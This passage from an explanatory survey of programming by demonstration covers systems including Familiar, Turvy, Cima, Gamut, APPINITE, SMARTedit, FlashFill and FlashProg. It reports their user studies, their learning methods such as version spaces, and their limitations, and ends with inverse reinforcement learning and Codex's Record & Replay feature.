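For part of the study, Paynter didn't let participants use multiple selection (selecting many objects and applying one command to all of them). Everyone then chose to use Familiar and managed to automate some of the repetition. *Automating iterative tasks with programming by demonstration* (Paynter and Witten, 1999) reports that when participants could use any method, they preferred multiple selection wherever it worked. In the image task, multiple selection couldn't save the files in the new format, so everyone used Familiar for that step.

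Two experienced users said they liked the spreadsheet's own fill tool because they could see where it would stop. They dragged the selection as far as they wanted the data to go.

Eager's users had complained of losing control, but Familiar's users did not. Paynter thinks this was because they already knew some of the applications, found the tasks tedious, and could choose whether to use Familiar. They had also had a tutorial, while the people in Cypher's study didn't know Eager existed until it appeared. So the difference may have had little to do with the design of the two systems.

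While converting the images, one participant accepted a wrong prediction and created a loop that uploaded the same file 60 times instead of uploading each file once. They made the same mistake when they repeated the task, and never found out. Paynter says this person was in a hurry, had little experience with computers, didn't understand the AppleScript commands well, and trusted Familiar too much. An explanation of the prediction might have revealed the problem, but the early version couldn't give one, and in the later version users still have to ask for it.

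## Turvy, Gamut and APPINITE, which let users explain an example

Familiar could explain its predictions to the user, while Turvy, Gamut and APPINITE let the user explain an example to the system by saying why they chose an object or pointing out what the choice depended on. Researchers call this extra information a hint.

Turvy was the first of the three. People who taught Metamouse had wanted to describe properties and relations in words, so David Maulsby next designed an agent that would watch a demonstration while listening to the user. Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander (1993), in *Prototyping an Intelligent Agent through Wizard of Oz*, tested the design without building it. A researcher hidden behind a screen played Turvy, using a second mouse and keyboard connected to the user's Macintosh.

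Maulsby explains in *The Turvy Experience* that the researchers had no way to implement the speech recognition. They also wanted users to invent their own ways of teaching, which would be hard if a designer had already fixed the commands.

### What Turvy could understand

A human could easily have understood too much, so Maulsby set limits on what Turvy could notice. It recognized words, digits, punctuation, capital letters and formatting such as italics. All the main tasks involved editing a bibliography, but Turvy didn't know what an author or a title was. It also picked out keywords instead of following whole sentences, so from "I want you to find surnames that come before a colon", it would take only "find", "before" and "colon".

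Maulsby worked out in advance what Turvy would infer from each example. When a user selected some text, Turvy looked at what was on either side of it, moving outward until it had a pattern that would find exactly that text. If a later example didn't fit, Turvy loosened the pattern, tightened it or added a special case. Turvy used hints to decide which features to try first, and it kept any feature the user had suggested or confirmed unless the user withdrew it.

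The pilot study had four participants and the main experiment had eight, who were three secretaries, four computer scientists and a psychology student. (A later article says the main experiment had seven.) Participants had up to six tasks, ranging from replacing underlining with italics to moving authors' initials after their surnames. They knew that a person was playing Turvy, but nobody told them what commands or vocabulary it understood.

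### Finding a surname

In one task, the user adds a heading such as "[Agre 88]" to each entry in the bibliography. Turvy therefore has to learn how to find the first author's surname. The entries below come from Maulsby and Witten (1997), in *Teaching Agents to Learn*, and the mistakes come from the transcripts of two users' sessions:

| How the entry begins | Turvy's choice | Correct choice | What Turvy learns |
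|---|---|---|---|
| Philip E. Agre: | None (the user demonstrates) | Agre | Take the word before the first colon |
| D. Angluin, C. H. Smith: | Smith | Angluin | Stop at the first comma or colon |
| Michalski R. S., J. G. Carbonell | S. | Michalski | Skip back over words that end in a period |
| Kurt van Lehn: | Lehn | van Lehn | Include a lowercase word before the surname |

Users' explanations often didn't help Turvy much. For example, when it chose Smith, the user said it should take the first author, which Turvy couldn't interpret. It asked for a demonstration, then suggested "word before first comma or colon", and the user agreed.

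When Turvy chose "S." in the third entry, the user told it to take the first word. That rule correctly gives "Michalski" there, but it would give "Philip" in the first entry and "D." in the second. Turvy instead asked whether the user had skipped back over words ending in a period, a rule that works for all the entries.

Turvy could also misunderstand what a hint referred to. To add the year to the first heading, the user said that the next step was to add the last two digits of the date, and then typed "88". Turvy took the hint to mean the digits the user had just typed, so it offered to type "88" in the next heading too. The user corrected this by selecting the digits at the end of the entry. Turvy always required a demonstration with a verbal instruction, partly because a demonstration like this one could show what the words referred to.

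### What people said without being asked

Users quickly settled on a small set of commands for controlling Turvy, such as "Do the next one", "Do the rest" and "Stop". They were much less forthcoming about which features mattered. They almost never volunteered that they were repeating themselves or that something was important, and none volunteered that one case was similar to another. They gave most information of this kind in answer to Turvy's questions.

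The wording of Turvy's questions made a big difference. "What's different about this case?" puzzled people. Pointing was even less successful. In the pilot study, when Turvy pointed at the colon after a surname and asked if it was important, users thought Turvy was about to copy the colon by mistake. Users themselves hardly ever pointed at anything except to select it for editing.

Proposing a guess worked best for Turvy. Users almost always replied with the correct feature, even when Turvy hadn't mentioned it. Peridot's users had tended to say yes to everything. Turvy's users may have been more critical because Turvy often asked just after choosing the wrong text, when they already knew something was wrong.

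Even so, Turvy's users sometimes accepted a bad guess. The researcher deliberately made Turvy a little slow to generalize, so in one session it asked whether it should look for the exact word "van" rather than any lowercase word. The user hesitated and said yes, although that pattern would fail on a surname beginning with "de".

### Learning to talk like Turvy

Users first talked about titles and authors' names, but soon learned to talk about colons and italics. Maulsby counted how many instructions used terms that Turvy could understand and how many used bibliographic terms. Turvy's terms came to dominate, even in tasks about names and dates. Users often put both kinds of term in the same instruction, as if translating for Turvy.

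They seem to have learned this vocabulary from Turvy, which described each pattern aloud the first time it searched for it. In the first pilot sessions Turvy didn't do this, and people had trouble answering its questions. Maulsby cautions that the groups were too small for statistical conclusions.

Talkative users went back to their own terms when they first met a difficult case, such as a title with a colon in it. The next time a similar case came up, they used more of Turvy's terms.

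Five of the eight users in the main experiment talked freely. The other three, all programmers, worked in silence until Turvy noticed the repetition and offered to take over. These three were more likely to tell Turvy to skip a difficult case than to explain it. A system that depends on explanations would therefore learn less from them, even if they could explain well.

All eight participants said they would use Turvy if it were real, but they thought it would be foolhardy to leave it unsupervised. They also doubted that they could have come up with such low-level descriptions entirely on their own. One person in the pilot study refused to work with Turvy at all because they believed a user would have to anticipate every special case, as a programmer does.

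### Cima, and whether the hints helped

A simulation like this can make an idea look better than it is, because the hidden researcher may use more intelligence than the rules allow. Maulsby later built Cima, a working version of the part of Turvy that learned to describe data.

Cima builds a rule by adding one feature at a time until the rule fits the examples and is specific enough to act on, as Maulsby and Witten explain in *Learning to Describe Data in Actions*. When the user gives a hint, Cima looks up its keywords in a thesaurus to find the features the user might have meant. It chooses each new feature first by whether the user suggested it, then by how well it separates the accepted examples from the rejected ones.

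Suppose a user wants to find local phone numbers in an address file and copy them without the area code. The file contains these numbers, and the local area code is 617:

- (617) 243-6166
- (617) 220-7299
- (617) 284-4707
- (403) 255-6191

After the user selects 243-6166 and 220-7299, Cima looks for three digits, a hyphen and four digits. It correctly predicts the third number but then predicts 255-6191, which isn't local, because it uses only the selected text and all four numbers have the same form. When the user rejects the prediction, Cima also checks the surrounding text and finds that the local numbers all follow "617)".

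If the user points at "(617)" while giving the first example, Cima includes it in the rule from the start and avoids the mistake. A hint in words is less effective here. If the user says "it follows my area code", Cima recognizes "follows" but not "area code", so it looks for numbers that come after a closing parenthesis. 255-6191 also comes after one, so the user still has to reject it.

Maulsby and Witten tested Cima on the examples and hints that people had given Turvy. Cima achieved 95% of Turvy's accuracy in predicting what the user would select. This suggests that the researcher's intelligence had not contributed much to Turvy's success, at least in learning to find pieces of text.

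But when Maulsby and Witten compared Cima's learning with and without hints, the hints made no significant difference on average. People had given some hints without referring to a particular example, and Cima applied these too widely, which led to rules that were too narrow. The researcher playing Turvy had apparently interpreted the same hints more cautiously without realizing it. Maulsby and Witten then changed Cima so that it favored the features mentioned in such hints but no longer had to use them.

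In the 1997 article, Maulsby and Witten conclude that even ambiguous hints improve learning, as long as the system has other knowledge to help it interpret and judge them. This knowledge matters because Cima's first results show that a system can lose the benefit of good hints by taking bad ones too literally.

### Gamut and the features that nobody can see

All the information Turvy needed about a surname was on the page, but in other programs important features don't appear on the screen. This is a common problem in games, which people can build by demonstration in Gamut. Richard McDaniel and Brad Myers described the system in *Getting more out of programming-by-demonstration* (1999). Wolber and Myers group it with systems that use "stimulus-response demonstration", in which the designer demonstrates both an event and the response to it.

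As McDaniel points out in *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, a chess bishop's appearance doesn't suggest that it can move only diagonally. A picture of a spaceship doesn't show how fast it is going. People who demonstrate a game know facts like these and may not notice that they have left them out.

A system like Eager has nowhere to put such information. Its users are working on an ordinary document or stack of cards, and notes about a hidden program would get in the way. Gamut's users know they are building a program, so they can draw whatever the program needs. A frame marks the part of the window that players will see, and the margins around it can hold other objects, such as a marker that shows whose turn it is. Users can also draw guides inside the frame, such as an arrow that shows a spaceship's speed and direction.

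To show Gamut how the spaceship moves, the user moves the ship and its arrow to the point where the arrow ended. The user also highlights the arrow's original position to indicate that this position matters.

Suppose the ship moves from (100, 200) to (130, 200), and there is an asteroid at (180, 200). Without the highlight, the demonstration would fit at least four readings:

- Move 30 pixels to the right.
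- Move to (130, 200).
- Move to a point 50 pixels to the left of the asteroid.
- Move to the end of the arrow.

With the highlight, Gamut considers only relations between the ship and the arrow, so only the last reading remains. If the arrow later points up, the ship will move up.

A hint like this can save a lot of searching. If a behavior depended on a relation between two of the 20 objects in a game, there would be 190 pairs to check. If the user highlighted the right two objects, only one pair would remain. Gamut would still have to infer how they were related, because highlighting identifies the objects but not what about them matters.

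An alternative is to show the user a list of possible interpretations of the example. McDaniel says this works well when a short phrase can describe each one. It is much less reliable when the choice is nested several layers deep in a program, because most users would struggle to tell the options apart.

Users can also tell Gamut when something should not have happened. Suppose a tic-tac-toe game lets blue move twice in a row. The user can reject the second move, but this negative example doesn't show why the move was wrong. Blue might have chosen the wrong square, or the game might already have been over. If the user has put a turn marker in the margin and highlights it, Gamut can look for a rule that depends on the marker.

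This takes some planning, because the user has to realize that speed matters, think of drawing an arrow, and highlight it at the right moment. Metamouse's users found it hard to invent useful construction lines, and Gamut's guides require similar ingenuity. McDaniel accepts that the user of such a system is still a programmer who does all the difficult conceptual work, but argues that demonstrating a program is far easier than writing one.

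### Asking why the user tapped

Users can sometimes explain an example in words instead of drawing. SUGILITE, a phone system that Toby Jia-Jun Li and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, learned tasks from demonstrations in ordinary Android apps. Li, Mitchell and Myers look back on five years of work on it in *Demonstration + Natural Language*. In the early version, the user described the whole task in one sentence, such as "order a cup of cappuccino". SUGILITE matched "cappuccino" to the menu item the user tapped, and so learned that the drink could change from one order to the next.

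This didn't explain choices that the sentence never mentioned, such as why the user picked one restaurant from a page of search results. APPINITE, an extension of SUGILITE, asks about these choices as the user makes them. Li, Labutov and colleagues (2018), in *APPINITE*, describe the process:

1. The user taps an item. An invisible layer on top of the app holds the tap back, so the list stays on the screen while the user explains the choice.
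2. If simple rules can identify the item, as with an icon labeled "OpenTable", APPINITE just asks the user to confirm the step. Otherwise, it asks the user to say or type the reason for the choice.
3. APPINITE represents the screen as a graph, which records each item's text, its position relative to other items, and any prices, distances or times it contains.
4. APPINITE turns the user's answer into a query and runs it on the graph. If the query finds only the item the user tapped, it becomes the data description for that step.

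If the query finds several items, APPINITE marks the tapped one in red and the others in white, and asks the user for another way to tell them apart. If the explanation doesn't fit the tapped item, APPINITE shows an error message. The user can also describe an item first and tap it only if the description is ambiguous.

### The cheapest flight or the first one?

Suppose a user searches for flights and taps the one at 8:00. It is first in the list, and it is also the cheapest, the earliest and the shortest. Next week the same search gives these results:

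| Departure, in the order listed | Price | Flight time | Explanation that would select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | $210 | 2 h 30 min | "The first one" |
| 13:00 | $140 | 3 h | "The cheapest one" |
| 7:00 | $190 | 2 h 45 min | "The earliest one" |
| 19:00 | $230 | 2 h | "The shortest one" |

APPINITE needs only one demonstration and the sentence "I want the cheapest flight" to produce a query that returns the flight with the lowest price. In its query language, "cheapest" becomes ARG_MIN, which finds the item with the smallest value, applied to a relation called containsPrice. The same query finds the 8:00 flight today and the 13:00 flight next week, if those are the cheapest.

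### How well people explained their choices

Before building APPINITE, Li and colleagues asked 45 online workers, mostly non-programmers, to do four tasks on a simulated phone and describe the intentions behind their actions. They told everyone to give descriptions that would still help if the data in the app changed. One group also received detailed guidance with examples.

All the descriptions written with the guidance gave a reason that would help a system generalize, such as choosing a film because it had the highest rating, compared with 88% of those written without it. But these figures leave out the 32% of responses that Li and colleagues discarded as irrelevant or careless. People automating their own tasks would probably take more care than paid workers, but a real system couldn't discard the bad answers so easily.

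Six people, five of them graduate students in technical fields, then tested APPINITE in 20 situations taken from eight apps. APPINITE produced the right query on the first attempt in 106 of 120 cases, or 88%. In the other 14, it did so after the participant reworded the explanation. APPINITE had to ask a follow-up question in 24 of the 120 cases, and 22 of these succeeded on the first attempt.

Every failure came from APPINITE misinterpreting the user's words. Its language parser was trained on only 840 examples, based on four of the eight apps in the test. Language models can now handle far more varied wording, so the 88% figure mainly reflects the technology of 2018.

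A more lasting limitation of the test is that the experimenter pointed to the feature each participant should mention, such as the price. The results therefore show that people could put a given reason into words that APPINITE mostly understood, but not how often they would have mentioned the right feature unprompted. Turvy's users had needed help with that step.

### What a reason adds to a second example

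A second example could also have shown whether the user meant the cheapest flight or the first one in the list, but the user might have had to wait for or find a list where those were different flights. An explanation works immediately, even if every example so far fits all the readings.

Explanations are especially useful when a user chooses an object because of a property it lacks. Cypher and colleagues note that it is difficult to demonstrate that you selected an object because it is not red. If you select a blue box, a green box and a yellow box, you may have meant "anything except red", "any box" or "blue, green or yellow".

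Suppose the system then offers to select a large red box near the edge of the screen, and you reject it. This rules out "any box", but you might have rejected it for its size or position instead of its color. Saying "not red" identifies color as the reason. Turvy could use this because it linked the word "not" to the next feature the user mentioned, then checked that the feature was absent from the example. Cima let users give a different kind of negative by marking an object as irrelevant, which told the system to ignore it.

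A hint can also introduce a property that the system wasn't using. In the phone example, two correct selections did not lead Cima to check the area code, but pointing at it once did. More examples of local numbers would also have fit the wrong rule.

Explaining an example works only if the system can represent the property the user describes. APPINITE's query language couldn't express "not", so it could not have used "not red". Its queries could find the lowest price but couldn't compare prices with a fixed amount, so it couldn't interpret "flights that are cheaper than $700" even though it had recorded all the prices. It also failed on "restaurants within walking distance" because nobody had specified how far that was.

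### When the reason is vague or wrong

Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019) found that people instructing an agent often used unclear or ambiguous concepts, such as "within walking distance", especially when describing the conditions under which it should act. They designed a successor to APPINITE that lets users first describe a task in general terms, then work with the agent to clarify whatever it can't interpret.

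Asking for clarification helps only if the system can detect that something is unclear. APPINITE could detect an explanation that matched several items or didn't match the one the user tapped, but not a wrong explanation that happened to fit. If the user tapped the 8:00 flight because it was the cheapest but said "the first one", the query would find that flight and APPINITE would accept the explanation.

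Follow-up questions have the same weakness. When two items match, APPINITE accepts any difference the user mentions that leaves only the right item, even if that difference has nothing to do with why the user chose it. Tinker's users could make the same kind of mistake by supplying a test that separated two examples but failed on a third.

A second demonstration would expose the mistake about the flights, because the next week the user would skip the 9:00 flight at the top of the list and tap the one at 13:00.

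## SMARTedit and FlashFill, which keep every program that fits

A second demonstration can rule out a wrong interpretation, but the system then has to find a better one. Eager, for example, showed a single guess and searched for another when the user did something different. *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2003) describes SMARTedit, a text editor that keeps every interpretation from the start. It removes those that don't fit each new example and chooses what to do next by a vote among the rest.

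### Building a version space

A version space is the set of all programs in a given language that fit the examples seen so far. Tom Mitchell devised version spaces for learning to sort things into classes, such as keys that open a door and keys that don't. Lau and colleagues extended the idea to programs that change a document.

In SMARTedit, an example is a pair of snapshots taken before and after an action. Each records the text, the cursor's position, the clipboard and any selected text. SMARTedit ignores the keystrokes in between, so if a user moves the cursor too far and comes back, or corrects a typing mistake, the snapshots are the same as if the user had made no mistake.

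Suppose the user moves the cursor from the start of line 5 to the start of line 6. "Move to line 6" and "move down one line" are both in the version space, but "move to line 7" isn't. If the user then moves from line 6 to line 7, only "move down one line" remains.

Most version spaces are far too big to list program by program, so Lau and colleagues build them out of smaller ones, mainly with two operations:

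- A union contains every reading from either of two spaces. For example, SMARTedit's space of cursor positions combines positions found by searching for text with positions given by row and column.
- A join pairs every reading in one space with every reading in another. In the example above, the row could be "line 6" or "one line down", and the column could be "column 1" or "the same column", so their join contains four readings.

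A program is a sequence of actions. If a program has three actions and each has 100 possible readings, there are a million possible programs, but SMARTedit only has to store 300 readings. It can also check a new example against each action separately. Ruling out half the readings of one action removes half a million programs at once.

This shortcut assumes that any reading of one action can be combined with any reading of another. That isn't always true, since a user can't paste before copying something, but a designer can keep the shortcut and accept some impossible programs.

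SMARTedit also stores the possible text searches compactly. Suppose the user moves the cursor to the start of an HTML comment, a hidden note that begins with "<!--". The user might be looking for "<", "<!", "<!--" or any longer string that starts there, up to the end of the file. SMARTedit stores only the longest and shortest of these strings. If the next comment contains different words, the longest string shrinks to the part that both comments share. If the user passes a "<p>" on the way, they can't have been looking for "<", so the shortest string becomes "<!".

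### A vote on where to put the cursor

SMARTedit gives each reading a weight, which is its estimated probability of being the intended procedure. The weights add up to 1. SMARTedit then applies the readings to the new text, and the probability of each output is the total weight of the readings that produce it:

P(*o*) = Σ P(*f*), summed over every reading *f* for which *f*(*i*) = *o*

Here *i* is the current state of the document and *o* is a possible next state.

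Suppose a user is working through a shopping list and wants to put the cursor just before each price. The first line is "Plums: 12", and the user moves the cursor from the start of the line to just before "12". Four readings fit this example, and they put the cursor in different places on the next two lines:

| Reading | Weight | "Red apples: 30" | "Pack of 6 eggs: 25" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to just after the next space | 0.4 | Before "apples" | Before "of" |
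| Move to just after the next colon and space | 0.3 | Before "30" | Before "25" |
| Move to just before the next digit | 0.2 | Before "30" | Before "6" |
| Move forward seven characters | 0.1 | Inside "apples" | After "of" |

On "Red apples: 30", two readings put the cursor before "30", and their weights add up to 0.5. The position before "apples" gets 0.4, so SMARTedit correctly puts the cursor before "30". It would have chosen the wrong position if it had followed only the reading with the greatest weight.

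The user accepts the position before "30", which gives SMARTedit a second example. This removes the readings about the next space and the seven characters. The two that remain have weights of 0.3 and 0.2, which SMARTedit scales up to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they add up to 1 again. The second example changes the vote on "Pack of 6 eggs: 25":

| Cursor position | After one example | After two examples |
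|---|---|---|
| Before "of" | 40% | 0% |
| Before "25" | 30% | 60% |
| Before "6" | 20% | 40% |
| After "of" | 10% | 0% |

After one example, SMARTedit would have put the cursor before "of". After two, it correctly puts it before "25".

In Lau and colleagues' example, a user wants to delete all comments from a web page, and the first comment follows the word "sample". After one demonstration, SMARTedit moves the cursor to the end of the word "example" in the next paragraph, with a probability of 36%. Its leading interpretation is "after the next 'ample'". The user presses "Try another guess", and SMARTedit moves to the start of the next comment, which had a probability of 26%. When the user accepts this, SMARTedit drops the interpretations based on "ample" and "sample". It then finds the third comment with a probability of 93%.

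### Where the weights come from

These percentages depend on weights that SMARTedit's designers set by hand. They reflect a built-in preference, much like the order of Peridot's rules, rather than how often SMARTedit is right. The designers gave text searches more weight than rows and columns and made five-character search strings the most likely, which is why "ample" beat the four-character "<!--".

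With so few examples, some preference like this is unavoidable. Lau and colleagues cite a result from learning theory about how many examples, *m*, would make any program that fits them a safe choice:

*m* > (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

|*H*| is the number of programs in the language, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable risk that a program exceeds it. For a language of 10³⁰ programs, an error rate of 10% and a risk of 5%, the formula gives 721 examples. The number grows slowly as the language gets bigger, but it is still far more than anyone would demonstrate. A user who gives one or two examples is relying mostly on the weights.

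### How many examples SMARTedit needed

Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 repetitive editing tasks, such as numbering the lines of a list or converting bibliography entries to another format. One of them demonstrated each task, and they counted how many repetitions SMARTedit had to see before its program did all the others correctly:

| Repetitions needed | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
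| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 19 | 1 |

The slowest task was reformatting an array of numbers. After two repetitions, SMARTedit's program worked on the next 16. The nineteenth crossed from one row of the array to the next, and two interpretations that had always agreed now gave different results. If the user had demonstrated this case earlier, three repetitions would have been enough. In another task, SMARTedit needed demonstrations of six of the seven repetitions, which left only one to automate.

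SMARTedit achieved these figures with an expert teacher. Lau and colleagues also asked six computer science undergraduates to do seven tasks, each with SMARTedit and then by hand. On average, SMARTedit began to save them time on tasks with about 15 or more repetitions. Two of the designers reached that point after five repetitions on the one task they tried.

The students had much more trouble with a task that needed a loop inside another loop, and only one completed it using nested loops. The others assumed that SMARTedit would learn when to leave the inner loop, but the user had to tell it each time.

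Users also had to press a button before and after each repetition. Lau and colleagues tried letting them press it only at the start of the recording. If the user then records five actions, the loop could be from one to five actions long, so SMARTedit keeps programs of every length. Another version recorded all the time, as Eager did, and kept programs that started at every action. This was less useful because the version space kept growing.

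### FlashFill, which sees only the result

FlashFill works out the rest of a spreadsheet column after the user types the result they want beside one or two rows, with no demonstration needed. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the method. Gulwani had studied online help forums for Excel and found that people most often explained what they wanted by giving examples, which an expert then turned into a program.

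Examples without steps leave more readings open, which is why Tinker's users had to show each step. FlashFill only rearranges short pieces of text, but there are still a huge number of candidates. Suppose a user takes "706" from the phone number "425-706-7709". Here are three of the many readings, with what they would do to a number that has an extra digit at the front:

| Reading | From "425-706-7709" | From "1-425-706-7709" |
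|---|---|---|
| The second number | 706 | 425 |
| The second-to-last run of letters or digits | 706 | 706 |
| Everything between the first and last hyphens | 706 | 425-706 |

FlashFill stores these programs compactly by separating choices that don't affect each other. A piece of text has a start and an end, and there may be many ways to describe each. If there are 50 descriptions of the start and 40 of the end, FlashFill stores 90 descriptions, which together represent 2,000 programs.

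FlashFill treats the whole output in a similar way. Suppose the user wants to turn "(425)-706-7709" into "425-706-7709". The output has 12 characters, and there are 2,048 ways to cut it into consecutive pieces. FlashFill might copy "-706-7709" as one piece, or copy "706" and "7709" separately and add the hyphens. But the 2,048 ways use only 78 different pieces. FlashFill draws a graph with a point at each position in the output and an arrow for each piece, labeled with all the ways to produce it. Every path from start to end represents a set of programs.

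When the user gives another example, FlashFill builds a second graph and keeps only the programs that appear in both. Sometimes no program does. For example, if "510.220.5586" should become "510-220-5586" and "235 7654" should become "425-235-7654", FlashFill needs a separate program for numbers with no area code. It puts the two examples in different groups. Tinker relied on the user for a test to tell such examples apart, but FlashFill looks for one itself, such as whether the cell contains at least three numbers.

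FlashFill ranks the remaining programs by simplicity. Programs that build the output from fewer pieces rank higher, as do programs that copy text from the input instead of inserting fixed text. Programs that identify a position by a pattern, such as "after the first hyphen", rank above those that count a fixed number of characters. Gulwani admits that some of these choices are subjective but says they have worked well.

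Gulwani's prototype also uses the candidate programs to find rows that need checking. For each row of the spreadsheet, it runs them all and fills in the answer if they agree. If they disagree, it fills in the top-ranked answer and highlights the cell, and the user can choose another answer or type a new one. It doesn't matter if several programs remain, as long as they agree on every row the user has.

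Gulwani tested the prototype on more than 100 problems from help forums and the Excel product team. It learned a program in less than a tenth of a second on average, and no problem needed more than four rounds of examples and corrections. The prototype solved every problem Gulwani found that FlashFill's language could express.

### When the right program isn't in the language

That result excludes problems that the language can't express, such as finding the day of the week for a date. SMARTedit's language has no branches, so it could not have learned the rule about missing area codes.

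When a language lacks the right program, the version space may become empty, which at least shows that something is wrong. It is worse if another program happens to fit the examples. One of Gulwani's colleagues, Ben Zorn, had a list of web pages with the number of visits to each, and wanted to count visits to pages in a "pictures" folder. He gave examples that copied the visit counts for those pages and put 0 for the others. The language had no test for the word "pictures", but the prototype still gave the right answers because its program checked whether the address contained six slashes, which was true of all the picture pages and none of the others.

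This worked for Zorn's list, but it would fail if someone added a page at "/um/people/sumitg/pubs/2011/talk.html". That address also has six slashes, so the program would count visits to a talk as visits to pictures. Highlighting can't reliably catch this kind of mistake, because if the program the user wanted isn't among the candidates, they may all give the same wrong answer.

### Showing the program or asking a question

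Microsoft included FlashFill in Excel 2013. John Walkenbach, a well-known author of Excel textbooks, warned that it "can also lead to lots of bad data", because users might not notice a few wrong results among many correct ones. Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, quote this warning and test two ways to help users find such mistakes.

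FlashProg is a tool for extracting data from documents. The user highlights a few examples in a file, and FlashProg highlights whatever else its top-ranked program would select. As many as 10³⁰ programs may fit the examples, so users can't look through a list of them.

One approach, Program Navigation, shows the top-ranked program in English. The user can click on part of the description to see up to five alternatives and preview what each would select.

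In the other approach, Conversational Clarification, FlashProg asks questions about the user's own data. It makes ten variants of the top-ranked program by replacing some of its parts with alternatives, then runs them on the file. Where a variant gives a different result, FlashProg asks the user which is right. In a bibliography, it might ask whether an author's name should be "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". The user can also answer that neither is right. FlashProg treats the answer as a new example and learns again.

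A question is useful only if the candidate programs give different results for it. In the shopping list, two examples left two readings, "after the next colon and space" and "before the next digit". Asking about "Pack of 6 eggs: 25" would settle which one to keep, but asking about "Lemons: 8" would not, because both readings put the cursor before the 8.

Twenty-nine people, all but one with some programming experience, tried FlashProg. Each extracted data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a biology experiment. They used a different version for each file: a basic one, one with Program Navigation, and one with Conversational Clarification. Mayer and colleagues varied which version went with which file, and counted errors at points where they knew mistakes were likely.

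| | Program Navigation | Conversational Clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Errors compared with the basic version | Fewer (p = 0.06) | Fewer (p = 0.01) |
| Time compared with the basic version | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Average usefulness rating, out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| People who used it when it was available | 13 of 29 | 27 of 29 |

Mayer and colleagues describe both reductions in errors as significant, but the one for Program Navigation misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Fewer than half the participants used Program Navigation. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people with this version may have made fewer errors because they spent longer looking at the screen.

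The evidence for asking users questions is stronger, and answering them didn't require users to understand a program or suspect that it was wrong. The result also fits with Turvy, whose users responded better to a specific proposal than to an open question. But more than 50 other people started the study and dropped out, so those who finished may have been unusually patient or capable.

People were somewhat more confident in their results after using Conversational Clarification (p = 0.07). They were not significantly more willing to trust the program on other files. That caution seems reasonable, since FlashProg's questions cover only differences that appear in the current file.

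### Why people didn't use these systems

FlashFill was the first product of its kind to reach a mass market, according to Mayer and colleagues. A few years earlier, Lau's *Why PBD Systems Fail* (2008) had argued that poor usability was one of the main reasons people didn't use programming by demonstration. It drew on user studies and informal feedback on three systems: SMARTedit; Sheepdog, which learned to fix computer settings by recording experts; and CoScripter, which recorded tasks on websites.

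Some of SMARTedit's problems came from its version space. If a user made a mistake in a demonstration, there could be no program left that fit all the examples. SMARTedit then made no predictions, and the user had to start again. The same thing could happen if a user accepted a wrong guess. Lau and colleagues had suggested giving a small weight to programs that don't fit, instead of removing them, but SMARTedit didn't do this.

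Users could see SMARTedit's leading guess, but they couldn't edit it. Someone who saw "set the font size to 12" and wanted a different size had to give more examples. SMARTedit's descriptions could also be hard to follow. It might describe making text bold as "set the CharWeight to 1", or list a series of small edits when users would have preferred "delete all hyperlinks".

Sheepdog gave no readable description of what it had learned, so the only way to find out was to run it. System administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau points out that even a system that is right 99% of the time will lose people's trust if the other 1% is destructive. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 20-step task will go completely right only about 82% of the time.

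CoScripter wrote its scripts as plain text that users could read and change, which made the scripts easier to trust and correct. But a script could go wrong halfway through and still report success, and few users watched closely enough to notice.

People also avoided these systems because using them took effort. SMARTedit was a separate text editor, and users felt it wasn't worth switching to for a quick edit. CoScripter's users sometimes spent longer looking for the right script than the task would have taken by hand. FlashFill avoids much of this effort, since people can use it on data already in Excel and see the results immediately. Lau gives no figures for how much each problem mattered, so the account is better evidence of what users complained about than of what would have persuaded them to use the systems.

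### Inferring rewards from behavior

Inferring a person's goals instead of a procedure poses a similar problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes behavior and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that would make this behavior the best choice. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes mathematically the set of all reward functions that fit a given behavior, which plays the same role as a version space.

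Suppose a commuter always goes to a café two minutes away and never to one ten minutes away. The commuter might want a short walk or might prefer the coffee at the nearer café. A reward function that scores every outcome as zero also fits this behavior, because it makes every choice equally good.

As in SMARTedit, the designer can choose among the candidates by adding a preference. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell added a penalty that favors simpler reward functions. But simplicity doesn't show whether the commuter cares about the coffee or the walk.

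If SMARTedit were given the correct result for every possible document, any programs left in its version space would behave identically, so it wouldn't matter which one it used. With reward functions, more observations of the same behavior may not help, because two reward functions can favor the same behavior in one situation and different behavior in another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about someone's best behavior doesn't determine the reward function.

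They show that observing the same person in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant, under a common model in which people choose better actions more often but not always. For instance, if the commuter's usual café moved to a street twenty minutes away, the next morning's walk would help show whether the coffee or the distance mattered more.

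## Record & Replay and Alloy, which write instructions from a recording

SMARTedit and FlashFill could choose only among programs that their designers' languages could express. A large language model can instead write the general procedure in English for a computer-use agent, which operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does. Such agents can often do a task from a typed request alone, but a request rarely covers details like how someone names their files, and describing a familiar task can be more tedious than doing it. Several developers therefore returned to demonstrations in 2025 and 2026.

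### Recording a skill in Codex

OpenAI released Record & Replay on June 18, 2026, as Vaughan (2026), in *Record and Replay*, reports. It began as a Mac feature of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. It turns a recording into a skill, which is a file of written instructions that an agent loads to carry out a particular kind of task. OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the documentation for the feature, suggests using it for jobs like filing an expense, booking a parking space or downloading a regular report:

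1. The user chooses "Record a skill", adds any helpful context to a suggested prompt, and gives permission to record.
2. The user does the task while Codex observes their actions and the contents of the windows.
3. The user stops the recording, and Codex drafts a skill. The draft explains when to use the skill, what inputs it needs, what steps to follow and how to check the result.
4. The user can edit the draft or ask Codex to refine it.

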